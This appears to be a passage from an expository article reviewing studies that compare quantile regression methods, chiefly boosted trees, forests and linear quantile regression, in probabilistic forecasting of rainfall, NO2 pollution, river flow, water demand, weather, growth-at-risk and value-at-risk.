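Two of these rows are quantile boosting, and LightGBM gained more than twice as much as gbm, an older boosting package for R. The researchers ran gbm with 500 trees and otherwise default settings. By default, each gbm tree makes a single split, so the model can fit nonlinear responses to each input but not interactions between inputs. The LightGBM trees could be ten splits deep, with at least 200 cases per leaf, and these settings came from earlier tuning on a similar problem. Nonlinear responses to single inputs may therefore reduce the loss by about 5%, and interactions perhaps by another 6%. These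 estimates are rough because the two runs also differed in other settings.

All six methods had adequate coverage over the whole data set, and the linear model was among the best from the 75% level upwards. LightGBM's advantage was therefore mostly in sharpness. That advantage was an average, and the gains varied a lot from gauge to gauge, so LightGBM wasn't the best method everywhere.

The test design may have favored the trees. A gauge's elevation and its distances to the grid points never change, so together they identify the gauge. The researchers cross-validated over gauge-months and don't describe holding out whole gauges. If months from one gauge were in both the training and test data, trees could learn patterns specific to that gauge, which they couldn't do at a place with no gauge. LightGBM's minimum of 200 cases per leaf limits this, since a gauge has only about 64 months of data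 on average. The forests have much smaller leaves, so they could benefit more.

Papacharalampous and colleagues expect linear methods to perform relatively better on smaller data sets. With 73,000 training cases for 17 inputs, estimation error hardly matters, and the linear model is less accurate only because of its linear form.

### Nitrogen dioxide in Madrid

Madrid restricts traffic when nitrogen dioxide rises too high, so the city needs to know the chance of a peak a day or two ahead. *Comparing quantile regression methods for probabilistic forecasting of NO2 pollution levels* (Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte, 2021) used about 61,000 hourly readings from 2013 to 2019 at one of the city's more polluted stations. It tested forecasts made at 10 a.m. for each of the next 60 hours. The 102 inputs included past nitrogen dioxide and ozone levels, a European pollution forecast and the calendar.

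The researchers took logarithms of the readings and compared seven methods. Linear quantile regression, quantile boosting and a neural network each predicted five percentiles, to which the researchers fitted a normal distribution. For nearest neighbours and the quantile regression forest, they fitted a normal distribution to the outcomes of similar past cases. NGBoost and the distributional random forest predicted the parameters of a distribution directly. The researchers also tried a hybrid version of three of the methods, in which an ordinary linear regression forecast the level and the method then learned the distribution of the regression's errors. The table gives the average CRPS.

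| Method | On its own | On the errors of a linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile boosting (LightGBM) | 8.04 | 8.10 |
| Neural network | 9.27 | |
| NGBoost | 9.40 | |
| Distributional random forest | 9.45 | |
| Linear quantile regression | 10.38 | |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.52 | 9.34 |
| Quantile regression forest | 11.86 | 9.97 |

Quantile boosting scored 23% better than the linear model, while the quantile regression forest scored 14% worse. Testing only the forest would have suggested that tree-based models don't suit this problem.

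The hybrid results suggest why. Much of the signal was linear, since yesterday's level and the European forecast carry over almost directly to tomorrow's level. A forest has to approximate that line with steps, and its score improved by 16% when a linear regression was fitted first. The same step did not improve boosting, presumably because its hundreds of small corrections had already approximated the line. Boosting could therefore improve on a linear model only through the nonlinear part of the signal, which was large here even after the logarithm had turned multiplicative effects into additive ones.

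More data may have widened the gap. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic forecasting approaches for extreme NO2 episodes* (Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte, 2020), used data only up to November 2017. In that version, boosting scored 9.5 and the linear model 10.9, a lead of 13% for boosting. The later version added two years of data but also used a different method to turn percentiles into a distribution, so the extra data may not explain all of the difference.

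The earlier version also tests warnings of peaks above the city's limit of 180 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly the 99.7% quantile of the readings. The researchers counted a warning whenever a model's predicted probability of exceeding the limit was above one half.

| Method | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile boosting | 73 | 23 |
| Linear quantile regression | 18 | 50 |
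| Neural network | 131 | 219 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0 | 0 |

Boosting is the only one of these four whose warnings were mostly right. The neural network caught more peaks, so a city that considers missed peaks worse than unnecessary traffic bans might prefer it.

Neither boosting nor the linear model was well calibrated, and both produced distributions that were too narrow. Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte don't consider this critical, because the main interest lies in the upper tail. That is hard to accept, because the median is nearly always below the limit, and in those cases a distribution that is too narrow understates the chance of a peak.

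### River flow

Hydrologists forecast rivers with models of how rain passes through soil and groundwater, which give a single flow value for each day. Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Hydrological Post-Processing at Scale*, ran one such model on 511 US catchments and used quantile methods to learn the distribution of its errors. They fitted the quantile methods separately for each catchment on 11 years of data (about 4,000 days) and tested them on the following 11 years. The only inputs were the hydrological model's flow predictions for the current day and the previous one to three days.

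Quantile boosting beat linear quantile regression only at quantile levels from 40% to 80%, and the linear model was better on every central interval from 60% to 99%. Trees had little structure left to model because the two to four inputs were closely related and the hydrological model had already handled the nonlinear behaviour of soil and storage.

Boosting had the narrowest intervals of any method. With three inputs, its 90% intervals were about 9% narrower than the linear model's in the median catchment. Boosting's intervals were too narrow, and its coverage was the furthest from the target for intervals between 60% and 97.5%. Quantile regression forests were among the best methods between the 20% and 80% levels, but they too were poor in the tails.

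The researchers' explanation is that trees can't extrapolate. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 20% of the predicted flow, and the highest predicted flow in the training years is 50 millimetres a day. If the model then predicts 80 for a flood, the 90% quantile of the error should be 20.5 millimetres, and a linear quantile model whose spread grows with the flow would give about that. The trees' forecast stays at 12.8, its value for a flow of 50, and covers 79% of outcomes instead of 90%. At the 99% level the trees would miss 7% of such days instead of 1%. These days are rare, but their errors in millimetres are large, so they weigh heavily in a catchment's average score.

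That can't fully explain the result, because boosting also did worse on the 60% interval. The settings probably contributed. The researchers ran gbm with 2,000 trees, no tuning, and its default of one split per tree. With only one split per tree, the model can't learn interactions, such as errors being larger when a high flow is still rising.

The differences were small, mostly within 3%. A plain average of all six methods performed best overall, improving on the linear model's pinball loss by up to 3.5%. The average took more than ten times as long to run as the generalized forest, and the linear model was by far the fastest. Papacharalampous and colleagues say that improvements of 50% or more, which often appear in the literature, are highly unlikely to occur regularly on large data sets.

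### Water demand

Trees did worse still at forecasting water demand in Patras, Greece. Papacharalampous and Langousis (2021), in *Probabilistic water demand forecasting using quantile regression algorithms*, forecast the next day's flow at 54 points in the city's network, using data from 2015 to 2020. Their 52 inputs were the flow on each of the previous seven days and 15 weather measurements for each of the previous three days. They trained the models on the first half of each series and tested them on the second.

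Boosted trees, generalized random forests and a small neural network did worse on average than linear quantile regression. The best single method was linear boosting, which builds a linear model by adding a small contribution from one input at a time. Papacharalampous and Langousis think trends in demand are probably the reason.

Trends would explain why the trees lost, since the second half of a growing series lies above anything the trees were trained on. But they can't explain why linear boosting beat ordinary linear quantile regression, because both can follow a trend. Shrinkage is a better explanation. A four-year series leaves about 730 training days for 52 inputs, and by the under-coverage formula the ordinary linear model's 97.5% quantile would cover only about 94% of new days. Linear boosting stops before it fits the training data as closely as it can, which keeps the weights of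 unhelpful weather inputs near zero. The river study is consistent with this explanation, because it had at most four inputs, so there was almost nothing to shrink, and linear boosting mostly did worse than the ordinary linear model.

Papacharalampous and Langousis also trained the trees to predict the level of demand rather than the change from the day before, a handicap that a forecaster could remove. The result is evidence against using trees without adjustment on a trending series, but much weaker evidence against trees with a suitable target.

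### Correcting weather forecasts

Meteorologists correct systematic errors in weather models with regressions trained on past forecasts and observations. Bakker, Whan and colleagues (2019) did this for hourly solar radiation at 30 Dutch weather stations, up to two days ahead, in *Comparison of statistical post-processing methods for probabilistic NWP forecasts of solar radiation*. They fitted a separate model for each season and each hour of the forecast, with 34 candidate inputs and about 3,200 training cases per fit.

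One study compared linear quantile regression, boosted trees, two kinds of forest, a neural network and two methods that assume a distribution. All seven performed similarly, though linear quantile regression and generalized random forests had the best average CRPS.

The tuned settings for the boosted trees show that interactions mattered little. The best configuration was 100 trees with a single split each, which is an additive model made of steps. This is partly because Bakker and colleagues divided the measured radiation by the amount expected under a clear sky, which removed most of the effect of season and time of day before they fitted any model. A tree model trained on raw radiation could have fitted those strong nonlinear patterns, and would probably have beaten a linear model given the same raw inputs. That result would have depended as much on how the forecaster prepared the data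 as on the method.

The sample was also effectively smaller than 3,200 cases, because these came from 30 stations on little more than 100 different days, and the same clouds often cover the whole of the Netherlands. The linear model needed less data because it used only about five inputs, chosen by stepwise selection.

Tree methods did, however, generally give the best-calibrated probabilities for particular amounts of sunshine, especially near clear sky. On clear days, the distribution of sunshine is narrow and close to its upper limit, and a tree can put those days in a separate branch.

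Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, corrected an ensemble of 20 forecasts at 175 German stations, training on about five years of data and testing on 2016. They didn't test boosted trees or linear quantile regression, but their results help separate the value of extra inputs from the value of nonlinearity.

| Method | Inputs | CRPS |
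|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | none | 1.33 |
| Linear model of centre and spread | gust forecasts only | 0.95 |
| Linear model of centre and spread, fitted by boosting | about 60 weather variables | 0.88 |
| Quantile regression forest | about 60 weather variables | 0.87 |
| Best neural networks | about 60 weather variables | 0.84 |

(The two linear models assume a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero. The word "boosting" here refers to linear terms, not trees.)

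Adding weather variables to the linear model cut the CRPS by 7%, and replacing that model with a forest cut it by a further 1%. Schulz and Lerch tested the difference between the forest and the boosted linear model at every station and lead time. The forest was significantly better in 35% of these cases and the boosted linear model in 33%.

The neural networks were the best method at 162 of the 175 stations. They trained on all stations together, with an input that lets the network learn each station's characteristics. Schulz and Lerch also found that forests trained on all stations together did worse than forests trained separately for each station. Pooling greatly helped the boosted trees in the influenza system Flusion, but each location there had very little data, whereas a German station had about 1,800 training days for each hour ahead.

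### Growth-at-risk

Economic records are much shorter. Central banks want to know how bad the coming year could be as well as what is most likely, and economists call the low quantile of future GDP growth, usually the 5% quantile, growth-at-risk. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, made the idea popular with a linear quantile regression for the United States that has only two inputs:

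$$q_\tau(g_{t+h})=\beta_0(\tau)+\beta_1(\tau)\,f_t+\beta_2(\tau)\,g_t.$$

Here g is GDP growth and f is the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions, which rises when credit becomes harder to get. When conditions tighten, the lower quantiles of growth fall sharply while the upper quantiles hardly move. According to *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a summary on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, this happens because tighter conditions go with lower average growth and a wider spread.

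The fall in the mean and the rise in spread add up in the lower tail but nearly cancel in the upper tail. Suppose growth is normally distributed, and a one-point rise in the index lowers its mean by 1 percentage point and raises its standard deviation by 0.6. The 5% quantile falls by 1 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 2 points. The 95% quantile changes by −1 + 1.645 × 0.6, which is almost zero. Every quantile is still linear in the index, so a linear quantile regression can fit this pattern without trees. A regression for the mean would estimate only the 1-point fall in the mean.

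Trees have very little data to learn from here. The Chicago index starts in 1971, which gives just over 220 quarters by late 2026. Only about 11 of them lie below the 5% quantile, and they come from a handful of recessions. Forecasts of growth over a whole year overlap from one quarter to the next, so the data cover only about 55 separate years.

Boosting could probably find one useful split. If all 11 bad quarters fell in the 25% of the record with the tightest conditions, 20% of the outcomes in that tight group would fall below the overall 5% quantile, compared with none in the calm group. The split search would easily detect a gap that large. But the tight group has only about 56 quarters, and its 5% quantile depends on the worst three of them, perhaps all from 2008 and 2009. After a second split, between tight and very tight, each side's forecast would depend on only one or two quarters.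 The linear model's estimates are uncertain too, but it estimates its slope from the whole record.

Adding inputs worsens the linear model's coverage too. By the under-coverage formula, two inputs have little effect with 220 quarters of data, but with 20 inputs growth would fall below the forecast 5% quantile about 9% of the time.

Short records also make it hard to tell which method is better. Over 100 independent test quarters, growth would fall below a perfect 5% quantile between one and ten times. A tree model and a linear model could have quite different true coverage and still produce the same count.

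### More data for the tail

Economists have mostly responded by finding more observations. *Investigating Growth at Risk Using a Multi-country Non-parametric Quantile Factor Model* (2021) pools 11 advanced economies. It uses Bayesian additive regression trees, which, like boosting, add up many small trees. The method repeatedly revises all the trees together, under a prior that keeps each one small, whereas boosting adds trees one at a time and stops early. At each quantile level, the model mixes these trees with a linear model and estimates from the data how much nonlinearity to use. The 11 countries provide less than 11 times as much information as one country would, because most of them fell into recession together in 2008 and 2020.

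*On Quantile Regression Forests for Modelling Mixed-Frequency and Longitudinal Data* (2025) uses a forest rather than boosting to relate climate variables to the low quantiles of GDP growth. Its data include 2,782 growth observations, so about 140 lie below the 5% quantile instead of 11. That is enough to fit trees if bad years in one country are informative about bad years in another.

Other studies keep the linear model and look for better inputs. *Words Matter* (2025) forecasts the 5% quantile of growth from the text of company documents. It uses a form of linear quantile regression designed for inputs that arrive more often than GDP figures. The weights on an input's many recent values follow a smooth pattern set by a few parameters, so the model doesn't have to estimate each weight separately.

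A conformal correction can repair the coverage of any of these models, and *Calibrated quantile prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (2024) applies the method to Growth-at-Risk forecasts. However, a one-sided correction at the 1% level needs a calibration set of at least 99 past errors, or nearly 25 years of quarterly forecasts.

Monthly inflation figures give models somewhat more training data than quarterly economic series do. In a 2023 working paper for the European Central Bank, Michele Lenza, Inès Moutachaker and Joan Paredes forecast the distribution of euro-area inflation with a quantile regression forest and a large set of inputs. The forest was competitive with good linear models and surveys of forecasters but did not clearly beat them. Its median forecasts also moved closely with the bank's published forecasts. They take this as a sign that staff judgment adds some mild nonlinearity to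 the bank's overwhelmingly linear models. The paper didn't test boosting.

### Value-at-risk

Banks have thousands of daily returns, so the length of the record is less of a problem for value-at-risk, the 1% quantile of a day's return. But observations in the tail are still scarce, because ten years of trading contain only about 25 days below that quantile.

Nearly all of what is predictable about a daily return is its spread. Volatility changes slowly, and calm and turbulent days come in runs. Simple models capture this well. A well-known one, from Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli in 2004, builds today's quantile from yesterday's:

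$$q_t=\beta_0+\beta_1\,q_{t-1}+\beta_2\,|r_{t-1}|,$$

where r is the return. With three coefficients, it sums up the whole history of past returns. A tree needs someone to supply that history as an input, such as a running average of recent volatility.

None of the three methods shown in the earlier S&P 500 comparison used trees, so those results don't reveal how boosting would have done.

Trees would be most likely to fail in a crisis, when volatility can exceed anything in the training data. Suppose the highest daily volatility in the training data is 2%, so the trees' lowest forecast of the 1% quantile is a loss of about 4.7%. If volatility then reaches 4%, losses exceed that forecast on 12% of days instead of 1%. To correct for this, the forecaster can divide each return by a recent estimate of volatility, train the trees to predict the quantile of that ratio, and multiply the prediction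 by the current volatility estimate.

Konstantin Görgen, Jonas Meirer and Melanie Schienle (2022) used generalized random forests to forecast value-at-risk for 105 cryptocurrencies. The forests did better than linear quantile regression, GARCH models and Engle and Manganelli-type models, most clearly in unstable periods. In simulations of more ordinary financial returns, they were roughly on par with the established methods.
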